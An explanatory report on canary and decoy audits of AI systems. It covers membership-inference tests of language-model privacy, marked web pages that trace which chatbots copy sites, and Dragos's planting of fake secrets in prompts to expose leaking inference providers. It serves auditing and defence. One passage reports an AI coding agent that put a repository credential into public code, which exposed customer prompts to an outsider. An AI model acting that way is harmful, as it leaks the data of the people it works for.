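An attacker who sees only the finished model has much less information, so the choice of canary matters more. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that developers have underestimated leakage by planting random tokens. Google, for example, planted such canaries for its report on PaLM 2, a 2023 language model. Attackers look for whatever a model has memorized best, which may not be random tokens.

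Panda and colleagues made each canary by adding a secret, usually a single token, to the end of an ordinary passage, and compared five ways of choosing the secret. They fine-tuned several open models on a set of conversations so that each model saw each canary about once. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained without differential privacy.

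| How the auditor chose the secret | Canaries caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.2% |
| Token that the model considered least likely | 7.2% |
| Rarest tokens in the training data | 15.0% |
| Pair of tokens that rarely occur together | 19.2% |
| New token added to the vocabulary | 49.6% |

A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Panda and colleagues explain that a model that has never trained on a token processes it very differently from one that has, so a new token that occurs only in canaries is easy to detect. The developer can delete the token's row after the audit. The test is fair even though no customer's email will ever contain such a token, because the guarantee is supposed to cover any possible record. However, the result gives little indication of how easily an attacker could detect a real email.

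They then audited GPT-2, a small 2019 model from OpenAI, after fine-tuning it with differential privacy at ε = 4. They tossed a coin for each of 1,000 canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data, and trained once. They then made 100 guesses about which canaries had been included, using only the probabilities that the finished model gave to text. Across four training setups, the average lower bound on ε, at 95% confidence, was 0.97 with new-token canaries and 0.09 with random ones. The highest bounds were about 1.3. This was the first audit to get a meaningful bound for a language model without access to its internals or many training runs.

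The audit also used a stricter confidence level of 99%, at which it could not have refuted the claimed ε of 4. With only 100 guesses, even a perfect score would have given a lower bound on ε of 2.99. To catch a false claim, an auditor needs enough guesses that a successful attack could produce a bound above the claimed ε.

The audit also depended on favorable conditions. The model saw each canary about 100 times during training. When Panda and colleagues shortened the run so that it saw each one about once, the bound fell to zero. The bound also fell to zero when the model learned to predict the whole canary instead of just the secret. In a main training run, the model learns to predict whole documents, mostly in a single pass, so this audit would probably find nothing there, whether or not the guarantee was correct.

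In a June 2026 study, Mitchell and colleagues tested whether more natural canaries, the emails they had generated by increasing a language model's randomness, could reveal that a privacy guarantee was too weak. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model with one copy of each canary and so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically meaningless. They considered leakage worrying if an attack identified 75% of planted canaries at a false-positive rate of 25%, which implies an ε of about 1.1.

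Only some of the model-written emails passed that threshold. Real emails, random tokens, made-up personal details and a version of Panda and colleagues' unusual token pairs all fell short. A developer who had used only those could have concluded that this tiny amount of noise was enough. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test new-token canaries, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two strongest designs is better.

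### Auditing text that a model has written

A hospital might keep its model private and give researchers only notes the model wrote about fictional patients. An attacker then can't query the model for the probability it assigns to a canary, but the released notes may still contain traces of the canary.

*The Canary's Echo*, the 2025 study that found ordinary openings useful in such canaries, also introduced attacks that use only the released text. One looks for generated passages that resemble the canary. A stronger attack estimates the canary's probability from how often each word follows another in the released text, and it works even if no generated passage looks much like the canary.

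Mitchell and colleagues replaced the word counts with a second language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails plus ten copies of each canary, then used it to generate 100,000 emails. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on those emails and checked whether it gave higher probabilities to the planted canaries than to the held-out ones. A canary might make certain words or topics slightly more common throughout the generated emails, and training a second model adds up these small changes. The table shows the share of planted canaries that each attack identified at a false-positive rate of 1%. Random guessing would identify 1%.

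| Type of canary | Word-pair counts | Second language model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Real Enron emails | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Design from *The Canary's Echo* | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Model-written emails, high randomness | 1.5% | 32.7% |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older attack, which its inventors had strengthened by generating several sets of synthetic text. Mitchell and colleagues gave both attacks a single set, arguing that a real attacker would have only what the developer released. The result still clearly shows that generated text can reveal which records a model trained on. Attacks on the model itself were considerably more successful in the same experiment, so releasing only the text gave some protection.

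The model in this experiment had no privacy guarantee to check, and the ten copies would complicate such a check. Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, and the limit for ten copies is roughly ten times ε, so an auditor who wants to test a claimed ε directly should plant each canary once. But even with three copies, the second language model detected at most 2.8% of the canaries. The attack may be too weak to test a guarantee for synthetic text, though it can reveal serious leakage of repeated records.

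### What the result tells a user

An audit's lower bound applies to the training procedure, the canaries and the attack that the auditor tested. A low bound does not rule out a better attack. Mitchell and colleagues describe a clean audit as necessary but often insufficient, and they advise developers to use a formal guarantee as well.

The formal guarantee covers only the data that the developer trained on privately. If a company fine-tunes a public model on customers' emails with differential privacy, the guarantee covers the emails but not the web pages that the original developer used. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, give this as a reason to train a model privately from the start. Their model, also called VaultGemma, is a 1-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2. Private training made the model much less capable. It scored 51.8%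 on one set of science questions, compared with 71.3% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size.

A user also needs to know what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. Some documents could appear in the training data up to seven times, which would raise the limit for their contents to an ε of about 14. At that level, a document could make a result a million times as likely. A phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages has even less formal protection. Google chose a broader unit for its phone keyboard. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes models whose guarantee covers everything one user contributed to training.

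Google tested VaultGemma with the usual 50-token completion test rather than the kind of audit described here. Sinha and colleagues ran the test on about a million passages from the training data and detected no memorization, even when they allowed small differences. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared had memorized some text. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same kind of memorization rate for models without a privacy guarantee.

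The VaultGemma result is reassuring about word-for-word copying, but it can't confirm that ε is 2, because a model with a much weaker guarantee might have produced the same result. In *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models* (2022), models trained at ε = 8 memorized none of the planted canaries, even with 256 copies of each. Those models were trained to suggest the next word as someone types, so the comparison with VaultGemma is rough.

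No developer appears to have published a canary-based lower bound on ε for a released language model. If one did, users would have to trust that it tossed the coins fairly and reported every guess. An outside auditor could toss the coins and hand over only the chosen canaries. But a developer that recognized them could leave them out of training, and the auditor would then find no leakage.

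## How can a website owner tell which AI products copy its pages?

A website owner can show each visitor a slightly different version of a page. If an AI product later repeats one version, the owner can tell which visit it came from. The owner can check for this by questioning a chatbot, without access to the AI company's internal systems or the model's probabilities.

Most of the relevant visitors to a website are crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. Companies use them to build search engines, collect training data and look things up while a chatbot is answering a question. A crawler identifies itself by sending a line of text called a user agent, such as "GPTBot" for one of OpenAI's crawlers, but this name can be false. AI companies publish the names of some of their crawlers, but an owner who blocks those still doesn't know whether the companies get the pages in some other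 way.

### A different page for every visitor

Seiden and colleagues used invented facts as markers. They bought 20 .com domains and gave each a fictitious person or company, such as a surrealist painter. Each page had ten gaps, which software filled with random details, such as the painter's home town, when a visitor arrived. The software recorded which visitor had received which details. It treated requests from the same network with the same user agent as coming from one visitor, and it always showed that visitor the same details.

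To help crawlers find the pages, the researchers submitted them to Google, Bing and Brave Search and hid links to them on four other websites. After waiting two months, they began questioning 22 chatbots in March and April 2026. The first prompt described the person or company without using any of the markers, told the chatbot to search the web, and asked for the missing details. A second prompt asked whether the chatbot had found other versions of the site, which might reveal copies made by other crawlers. In one exchange, ChatGPT said the painter grew up in "Larrymouth" and later moved to "Karenmouth". The researchers could look up both invented towns to see which visitor had received them.

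More than 4,000 different visitors came to the 20 sites, so mix-ups were a real danger. The researchers discarded 928 of the 2,325 apparent markers in the first round of answers. Two thirds of the discarded markers were numbers, which a chatbot can produce by coincidence. Another 207 were values that the software had accidentally served to more than one visitor. An owner who repeats the test could avoid both problems by using long invented names and using each only once.

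### Where the chatbots got the pages

Eighteen of the 22 chatbots returned usable markers. The other four, DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid, often replied that they could find no such person or company. For each chatbot, the table lists the visitors that had received the markers it returned.

| Visitor that received the marker | Chatbots that returned it |
|---|---|
| A declared crawler of the chatbot's own company | ChatGPT, Copilot, Duck.ai, ERNIE, Gemini, Granite, Llama, Nova, Perplexity |
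| Google's search crawler, for another company's chatbot | Grok, Kimi, Perplexity, Qwen, Reka, Step-3 |
| Brave's search crawler | Claude, Venice, Vibe |
| A visitor that looked like an ordinary browser | ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka, Solar |

The first row is a check on the method because it matches what the companies say about their own crawlers. The links between Brave and the three chatbots in the third row were also public knowledge, but Seiden and colleagues found no public documentation of the six links to Google.

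Google doesn't run its crawler for xAI or Alibaba, so Grok and Qwen probably got these pages through Google's search results. All of these visits came from Google's own network, so it's unlikely that someone else was using the Google crawler's name. Brave doesn't publish its network details, so the researchers looked up their sites on Brave Search and found excerpts with markers that they had served to the same network. The markers don't show how a chatbot company obtained the search results. It might have paid the search engine for them, or bought them from a firm that copies results pages without permission.

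Some of these links are much better supported than others. Claude's first-round answers contained 88 markers served to Brave's crawler, drawn from all 20 sites. Reka's link to Google rested on three markers from three sites. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, returned markers served to 21 different browser-like user agents, each on a single site. Seiden and colleagues infer that Kimi's crawler rotates through a long list of user agents, possibly to avoid detection. Blocking these user agents is difficult because ordinary readers' browsers may use them too.

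It may be even harder for an owner to stop chatbots from getting pages through a search engine. Blocking an AI company's crawler doesn't help if its chatbot gets the page from Google, and leaving Google's index would also hide the site from people who search for it.

### Reddit's marked post

Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) centers on the search engine route. Reddit filed it that October against Perplexity and three companies that collect web data: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. In May 2024, Reddit had told Perplexity to stop using its content. Perplexity replied that it wasn't training models on the content and would respect Reddit's robots.txt, a file in which a website asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. According to Reddit, Perplexity's citations of Reddit then rose forty-fold.

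Reddit suspected that Perplexity was getting Reddit posts from Google's results pages through three data companies that disguise their software as human searchers. According to information Reddit subpoenaed from Google, the three companies used software to view results pages containing Reddit content about three billion times in the first 13 days of July 2025.

Reddit made its marked post to test this suspicion. Reddit says that only Google's search engine could crawl the post. Perplexity's answers contained it within hours, so Reddit concluded that Perplexity or one of the other defendants must have copied it from Google's results.

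This is the most likely explanation, provided that nobody else could open the post. Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file, so Reddit will need to show how it kept other visitors out. A second post that even Google couldn't crawl would have been a useful control, because if Perplexity had repeated that one too, the text must have leaked in some other way. The test also doesn't identify the supplier, since the result would be the same if a company that Reddit hasn't sued had supplied the text. Seiden and colleagues' results independently support the route through Google, because Perplexity also returned markers that they had served only to Google's crawler.

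The defendants have mostly argued about the law. In January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), Perplexity told the court that too many steps separated it from the alleged misconduct, and that Reddit could not hold it liable merely for buying scraped data. SerpApi's *Reddit promised its users an open internet then it closed the door* maintains that the company organizes public search results and does not sell access to Reddit content. In Reddit's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026), Reddit's lawyers pointed out that the defendants had not tried to deny getting around the technical barriers. Their silence is weak evidence that they did so, because they were asking the judge to dismiss the case on the grounds that the complaint would fail even if its facts were true. SerpApi has since denied the substance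 of the claims.

On July 31, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed the main claims against Perplexity and SerpApi to proceed. They accuse the companies of bypassing SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated software out of its results pages. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the judge found the allegations plausible but dismissed the claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment and one claim about supplying tools for copying. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, reports that SerpApi responded with antitrust counterclaims on August 28. The court has not yet decided what the marked post proves.

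### Pages that no search engine had found

Some of Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still describe their pages after they had blocked its crawlers. In August 2025, Cloudflare tested this with new domains that no search engine had indexed, which ruled out search results as the source (Corral, Singhal and colleagues, *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*). A robots.txt file barred all crawlers from the domains, and the server refused requests from Perplexity's declared crawlers, but Perplexity still described the pages in detail.

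Cloudflare recorded visits from a program that presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and used addresses outside Perplexity's published range. When Cloudflare blocked this program too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and lost details found only on the original pages. This change is better evidence than the visits alone because it connects the visits to the answers. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler stopped after reading the robots.txt file or reaching a block page.

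Cloudflare estimated that the disguised program made 3 to 6 million requests a day across the web, in addition to 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's declared name. Perplexity disputed the first figure, saying that Cloudflare had counted unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser company, and that Perplexity used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day (TechRadar, *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*). It also described its visits as responses to users' questions, not crawling. In a statement quoted by Daring Fireball (2025), Perplexity suggested that Cloudflare had wanted publicity. Cloudflare does sell protection against crawlers, and its post promotes that service.

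If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare's daily total is far too high. But that error wouldn't explain how Perplexity could describe the closed pages, since doing so would have taken only a few requests. A marker can't show whether a program that fetches a page for a user has to obey robots.txt.

Giving each visitor a different marker would have helped settle the argument about BrowserBase. If Perplexity had repeated a marker served only to the disguised browser, the page must have come from that visit, whoever owned the server. In 2026, Seiden and colleagues found that Perplexity repeated only markers served to its declared crawler and to Google's. This doesn't refute Cloudflare's finding, because Cloudflare saw the disguised visits when the declared crawler was refused, and Seiden and colleagues never set their server to refuse it. Corral and colleagues had also predicted that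 the behavior would change once they published their post.

### What happens after an owner blocks crawlers

After their first round of questions, Seiden and colleagues took ten of their sites offline and added a robots.txt file barring all crawlers to the other ten. They questioned the chatbots again one and two weeks later. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups. Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, was the only chatbot the researchers reported as having stopped for both groups.

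The table shows how many markers remained in all the chatbots' answers after the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. Before the removal, there were about 700 markers for every ten sites.

| Change to the ten sites | After one week | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taken offline | 461 | 280 |
| Barred crawlers with robots.txt | 739 | 652 |

Taking a site offline reduced copying from it, but slowly. The robots.txt file had little effect within two weeks, probably because chatbots or search engines had already stored the pages. The file might work better on sites that barred crawlers from the start, which the researchers didn't test.

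Perplexity returned no usable markers from the barred sites after two weeks, but still returned some from the offline ones. This may be because an offline site can't deliver a robots.txt file, so a company may not learn that the owner wants the content removed. But the researchers questioned each chatbot only once at each stage, so the difference could also be chance.

Amazon's chatbot, Nova, did the opposite, returning nothing usable from the offline sites but continuing to return markers from the barred ones. A chatbot that fetched pages live and ignored robots.txt would behave like this. But the two groups contained different sites, and Seiden and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that any crawler ignored robots.txt. An owner could check for this by changing all the markers on the day the ban begins. If a chatbot then repeats a new marker, something copied the page after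 the ban, while an old marker suggests a stored copy.

### Retrieval or training

None of these tests shows that a company trained a model on the pages. Reddit's post appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours, far too soon for a company to train and release a new model. In its complaint, Reddit describes Perplexity's product as a database of retrieved pages combined with another company's language model.

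Seiden and colleagues waited two months, so timing is less decisive in their study, but they also think their method mostly detected retrieval. No chatbot returned a marker served to GPTBot or ClaudeBot, the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect training data. That doesn't rule out training, because a model could train on one page about an unknown painter without learning to recall her home town.

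An owner can learn more by changing the page and asking again. The table shows what to expect if the answer comes from only one source.

| Check | Page fetched live | Stored copy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the marker can first appear | As soon as the page is online | After a crawler has visited, often hours to weeks later | When a newly trained model comes out, usually months later |
| Owner takes the page offline | It disappears at once | It remains until the copy expires | It can remain for as long as the model is in use |
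| Owner replaces the marker | The new one appears | The old one remains until a crawler returns | The old one can remain |
| Tester turns off web search | It disappears | It disappears | It can remain |

A chatbot may use several sources. ERNIE, from the Chinese search company Baidu, returned markers served to a browser-like visitor when the sites were open. It returned markers served to Baidu's search crawler only after the researchers had taken sites offline or barred crawlers. ERNIE may have used a stored copy when it couldn't fetch the page, although the first round of questions may have failed to bring out the search crawler's markers.

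A marker that survives for two weeks after removal is therefore poor evidence of training. The best evidence would be a marker that a model can still produce with web search turned off, months after the page disappeared. Even then, the model might have learned the marker from the test itself, because a chatbot's company may keep a conversation in which the chatbot repeats the marker and later train on it. Seiden and colleagues turned off chat history and training on their conversations wherever they could. An owner can also test for training by putting separate random strings on other pages, as with data watermarks, and not asking chatbots about those pages until a new model comes out.

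### Crawlers with forged names

An owner who relies on the names in a site's visitor log can blame the wrong company. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a credential thief who posed as AI companies' crawlers. hrbrmstr helps run a group of honeypots (decoy servers that record what intruders do) and had planted files on them containing honeytokens, in this case fake keys to Amazon's cloud service.

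Between August 29 and September 3, 2026, machines rented from Google Cloud searched the honeypots for files that might contain passwords or AI companies' access keys. In each run, they rotated through 43 to 473 forged user agents, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot and GrokBot. The honeypots gave out 52 sets of decoy keys. On the first day, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and within ten seconds began trying them on Amazon's cheapest text-generating model. Amazon refused all 19 requests, and the attempts triggered alerts. The author couldn't tell whether one person or several was running the machines.

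An owner who saw only the names would have thought that several AI companies were looking for passwords. The deception was easy to detect because xAI publishes the network addresses that the real GrokBot uses, and these requests came from other addresses. If a company publishes no list, an owner can sometimes do a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the domain name registered for a network address. A visitor that claims to be GrokBot but has an address registered to Google Cloud fails this check too.

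Forged names can also mislead an owner who uses markers. Suppose an impostor calls itself GPTBot, the name of OpenAI's crawler, then copies a page and sells it to a different AI company. When the marker appears in that company's chatbot, the owner may conclude that OpenAI supplied the page. Seiden and colleagues reduced this risk by recording each visitor's network as well as its name. But if a cloud company's crawlers shared a network with its customers, an impostor could rent a server there and pass the check. Comparing the visitor's exact IP address with a published list of the crawler's addresses is safer. No such list exists for a visitor that claims only to be Chrome, so the marker can show that a chatbot received the page from that visit, but not who made the visit.

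## What happens to a prompt after it is sent to an AI service?

Website owners can use markers to trace where their public pages go. But people also send AI services text they never meant to publish, such as contracts, medical questions and code with passwords in it. Several companies may handle that text before an answer comes back, and the user often knows the name of only one. In 2026, the security company Dragos put decoys in nearly two million prompts to find out where such text ends up.

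### The companies between a user and a model

Suppose a law firm uses an app that summarizes contracts. When a lawyer pastes in a contract, the app adds its own instructions and sends everything to a router, a service that gives apps access to many models through one connection. The router passes the prompt to an inference provider, which runs the model and returns the answer by the same route. Rašić (2026) explains in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* that customers of OpenRouter, one such router, can ask for the cheapest, fastest or best host for a model. OpenRouter advertises more than 600 models across more than 80 providers.

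Some providers don't run the model themselves but forward the prompt to another company. Encryption hides the prompt from outsiders while it travels, but every company on the route can see the whole prompt and answer, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the news site anoni.net's account of the Dragos study. The law firm may have a contract only with the company that made the app.

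A prompt can also leak before it reaches a router. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez et al., 2026) examined the websites and apps of nine chat services. Several passed chat titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies, often with an identifier that could tie them to the user. Some put conversations at web addresses that anyone could open, so an advertising tracker that received the address could read the entire conversation. An inference provider's promise not to store prompts does not prevent these leaks.

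### What zero data retention promises

When other companies' software sends prompts to its models, OpenAI normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may include prompts and answers. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their text out of these logs, but OpenAI has to approve them. OpenRouter offers zero data retention as a setting that sends a customer's requests only to endpoints with a policy of not storing them. An endpoint is a provider's access point for one model, and a provider can have different policies for different endpoints.

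Zero data retention has exceptions. An older version of OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* guide defined the term to mean that a provider "will not store your data for any period of time". OpenRouter now promises only "no routine storage". The table shows what each company's current rules allow even when zero data retention is on.

| Exception | OpenRouter | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected child sexual abuse material | May keep it for human review and reporting | Keeps suspect images for human review |
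| Safety monitoring | Google may keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days, if the customer's settings allow it | May keep flagged content for certain customers and models, after notifying the customer |
| Caching | Does not count temporary copies in memory as retention | May keep encrypted data computed from the prompt for up to 24 hours |
| Outside tools | The tool's operator sets its own policy | The tool's operator sets its own policy |
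| Features that need storage | Stores prompts if the customer asks it to | Does not cover saved conversations, uploaded files or batch jobs |

By default, OpenRouter allows the safety-monitoring exception for ordinary accounts, even on requests marked for zero data retention, but excludes it for enterprise accounts.

OpenRouter's zero data retention setting mainly controls which providers can receive a prompt, and it relies on each provider's stated policy. If OpenRouter can't establish a clear policy, it assumes that the provider both stores prompts and trains on them. But a provider can break its stated policy. After reading the Dragos study, Rašić called the setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule".

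### One secret for each prompt

HD Moore led the team behind the study. He is Dragos's chief research officer and the creator of Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer defenses. From July to November, the team sent its prompts to widely used AI services and waited for someone to use what was in them. Moore (2026) published the results on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists the types of decoy: keys to empty Amazon Web Services accounts, server passwords, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories. The team used each secret only once, in a prompt to a single provider. It also controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use a secret.

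Suppose the team sends key A to one provider on August 3 with zero data retention on, and key B to another provider a minute later with that setting off. If a stranger tries key A in September, the team can look up which prompt leaked, when it was sent, which provider received it and whether zero data retention was on. If both prompts had carried key A, the team would not have known which provider to investigate.

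The secret identifies which prompt leaked, but not necessarily which company leaked it. If the first provider forwarded the prompt to a second, either could be responsible. An auditor can narrow this down by sending some prompts through the router, some directly to the first provider and some directly to the second. If only the prompts that passed through the first provider leak, that provider is probably at fault.

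An auditor can learn more about a prompt's route from the request itself. If the prompt includes the web address of an image on the auditor's server, the server can record the network address of the machine that fetches the image. If that network address belongs to a company that should have had no part in the request, the prompt has probably traveled further than the customer was told. An auditor can also send a malformed request, because the resulting error message may have a format that only one company's software uses. Neither method is conclusive, since a company can fetch images through someone else's network or rewrite error messages before passing them on.

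### Thefts at three providers

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three hosting companies. The earliest theft began in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every prompt the team sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple hundred decoy AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and attempted to add their own users. The decoy keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's systems. On November 1, the same attackers began using ARTEX, an AI tool for finding ways into computer systems.

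This is the study's best evidence, because neither a security scanner nor a curious employee would normally try to add users to a stranger's account.

Dragos concluded that the attackers almost certainly also copied real customers' prompts, because the providers were processing those alongside the decoys. This inference is reasonable for the largest breach, because the attackers took every decoy sent in those windows and so don't seem to have been choosing particular prompts. But Dragos could observe only its own decoys, so it can't say how many customers lost data.

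In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts carried a request for zero data retention. Moore, quoted by Constantin, said, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". The theft doesn't prove that the providers had stored these prompts, because an intruder with access to the machine that runs a model can copy each prompt as it arrives, even if the provider deletes it a second later.

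Together AI, an inference provider, has explained in some detail how it lost customers' prompts. Its notice, *Security event*, concerns some of the prompts it received in June and July 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, Together had collected samples of requests to three models for software testing and stored them in a private repository. Most of the requests dated from four days between June 24 and July 14. An AI coding agent then put a credential for that repository into Together's public code. An outsider used the credential to download the samples, which included five of the researchers' decoys. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider tested secrets found in the samples.

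The outsider didn't need to break into the machines that ran the models, because they found a copy of the prompts that the company had made for another purpose. The company says it was authorized to make that copy. The decoys could reveal that the prompts had leaked, but explaining how required access to Together's records. The dates would fit the earliest of the three breaches Dragos described, but Dragos has not named the companies.

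### Resellers who read the prompts

Rašić argues that providers broke their promises rather than suffered a security breach. That can't be true of the thefts, but some of the other leaks happened without a break-in.

In an inference marketplace, sellers compete to answer requests, and each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. According to Dragos, sellers can see and store the prompts they receive just by switching on logging. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that the sellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and that they tried to log in to the researchers' test servers one attempt at a time.

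The login attempts are much stronger evidence of misuse than an opened link, because ordinary software rarely takes a password out of a customer's prompt and tries it on the customer's server. The slow, separate attempts suggest people working by hand, although a simple program could produce the same pattern. Dragos has not named the marketplace or said that it belongs to OpenRouter, so customers can't tell from the finding whether their own prompts went through it.

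### The links that MiniMax opened

Dragos also reported that a Chinese AI lab's systems had fetched links from more than half the prompts the team sent to the lab's models. For prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two thirds. It should have been much lower if those settings had prevented the lab from extracting and storing links. The higher share doesn't mean that the lab singled out private prompts, because the same settings can change which provider receives a request.

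The lab was MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. A Korean news article, 송's *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (2026), reports that OpenRouter had already emailed users to warn that third parties might have read prompts sent to MiniMax models and the models' answers. Test links had been opened 40 to 130 hours after the researchers sent them.

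A model needs a prompt only while it is writing the answer, which usually takes seconds or minutes. The test links appeared nowhere else, so whoever opened one 40 hours later must have found it in a saved copy. An immediate visit would be weaker evidence of storage, because software can fetch a link while handling a request and store nothing. A longer delay makes a temporary cache a less likely source. OpenAI's cache, for example, expires after 24 hours.

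Even so, the stored copy might contain only the link. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* summarizes an explanation of this kind that MiniMax gave on November 24. MiniMax said its security monitoring software had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The requests included some that OpenRouter's report had identified as zero data retention. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and IP addresses, and that in the requests it checked, it had found no sign of prompts or answers reaching third parties. It said it had since turned the software off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed, and had deleted the links from its logs.

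This explanation accounts for both the large number of opened links and the delay, and it doesn't require anyone to have read a prompt. On November 27, Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) still attributed the visits to unidentified parties, based on the Reuters report. MiniMax may well be right that the visitor was its own software, but it has made this harder for outsiders to check by deleting the logged links.

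Even if this explanation is correct, MiniMax may still have violated the privacy setting. Its software stored part of the customer's prompt, and that part can be highly sensitive. Many file-sharing services let anyone with the link open a document, so software that opens the link may download a confidential document that was never in the prompt.

A different kind of decoy could test whether MiniMax's systems kept only links. The auditor could describe a web address in words, giving the name and the ending in separate sentences, so that software looking for links wouldn't recognize it. A visit to that address would suggest that a person, or a more capable program, had read the surrounding text, though a lack of visits would prove little.

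Customers may not have known that MiniMax was handling their prompts. iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026) describes data going from the United States to China even when the customer had asked for zero data retention. Someone who picks an American host for a Chinese model may assume the host runs its own copy, when it actually forwards each request to the model's developer. Dragos also recorded large US providers returning to fetch links after a request.

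### How the companies responded

OpenRouter acted three days after Dragos published. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had removed three providers, withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers. It also said that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Some of the 125 endpoints belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged, but others lost that status as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of leaks.

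By December 1, OpenRouter still hadn't named the three providers it removed. They may not be the three whose prompts attackers stole, although The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports the removals and the thefts together. OpenRouter said only that it had based the removals on its own investigations, so a provider might have been removed for ignoring its privacy policy instead.

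OpenRouter links to Together's notice, a preliminary incident report from Phala, and a privacy notice from Novita about MiniMax requests on its service. It adds that not every affected provider has published anything. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told customers who had used MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash on its platform to treat every secret they had sent to those models as exposed. This is more caution than MiniMax's account would require, but it makes sense for a customer, since a key is easy to replace and it may be impossible to find out who has seen it.

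Dragos sells security services, and Moore's article tells companies that they need canaries, so alarming results were in its interest. But two of the main findings have support from companies that would have preferred to deny them. Together confirmed that an outsider had downloaded decoys along with its customers' prompts, and MiniMax admitted opening links from requests marked for zero data retention. The details of the other thefts and the account of the resellers still rest largely on Dragos's word, and nobody can check them with the companies involved until those companies are named.

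OpenRouter is now adapting the researchers' method to run such tests continuously, and is checking network routes for requests that providers forward to third parties. A provider must pass validation before an endpoint regains its status. These tests will work only if providers can't tell the decoys from customers' prompts. If every test came from the same account or contained the same kind of key, a careless provider could handle those requests properly and still mishandle the rest.

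Customers have some control over where their prompts go. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* points out that turning off training in OpenRouter's account settings excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them. Customers can turn on zero data retention separately, for a whole account or a single request. By default, OpenRouter also allows providers that may collect data, but customers can refuse them. Dragos advises customers to choose the exact providers they use, check that the privacy settings change where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. Sending sensitive material directly to a large provider means trusting fewer companies, though that provider can still suffer a breach.

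When someone runs an open model on their own computer, no other company handles their prompts. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks running a model this way is worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

### What a test without alarms can rule out

A company can run a smaller version of this study on its own provider. Suppose it plants a different decoy in each of 3,000 prompts and nobody uses any of them. If every prompt had the same chance p of setting off an alarm, independently of the others, then

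chance of no alarms = (1 − p)^3,000

When p is 0.1%, this comes to about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the alarm rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without an alarm

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. By the same rule, an auditor needs about 300 unused documents to show that a membership test's false-positive rate is below 1%.

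A limit of 0.1% still allows serious losses. A business that sends a million prompts a month could have 1,000 of them misused without contradicting the test result. The largest theft that Dragos found involved a couple hundred keys out of nearly two million prompts, or about one prompt in 10,000. If each of those keys had set off an alarm, a test of 3,000 prompts drawn at random from the study would have missed them all about 74% of the time.

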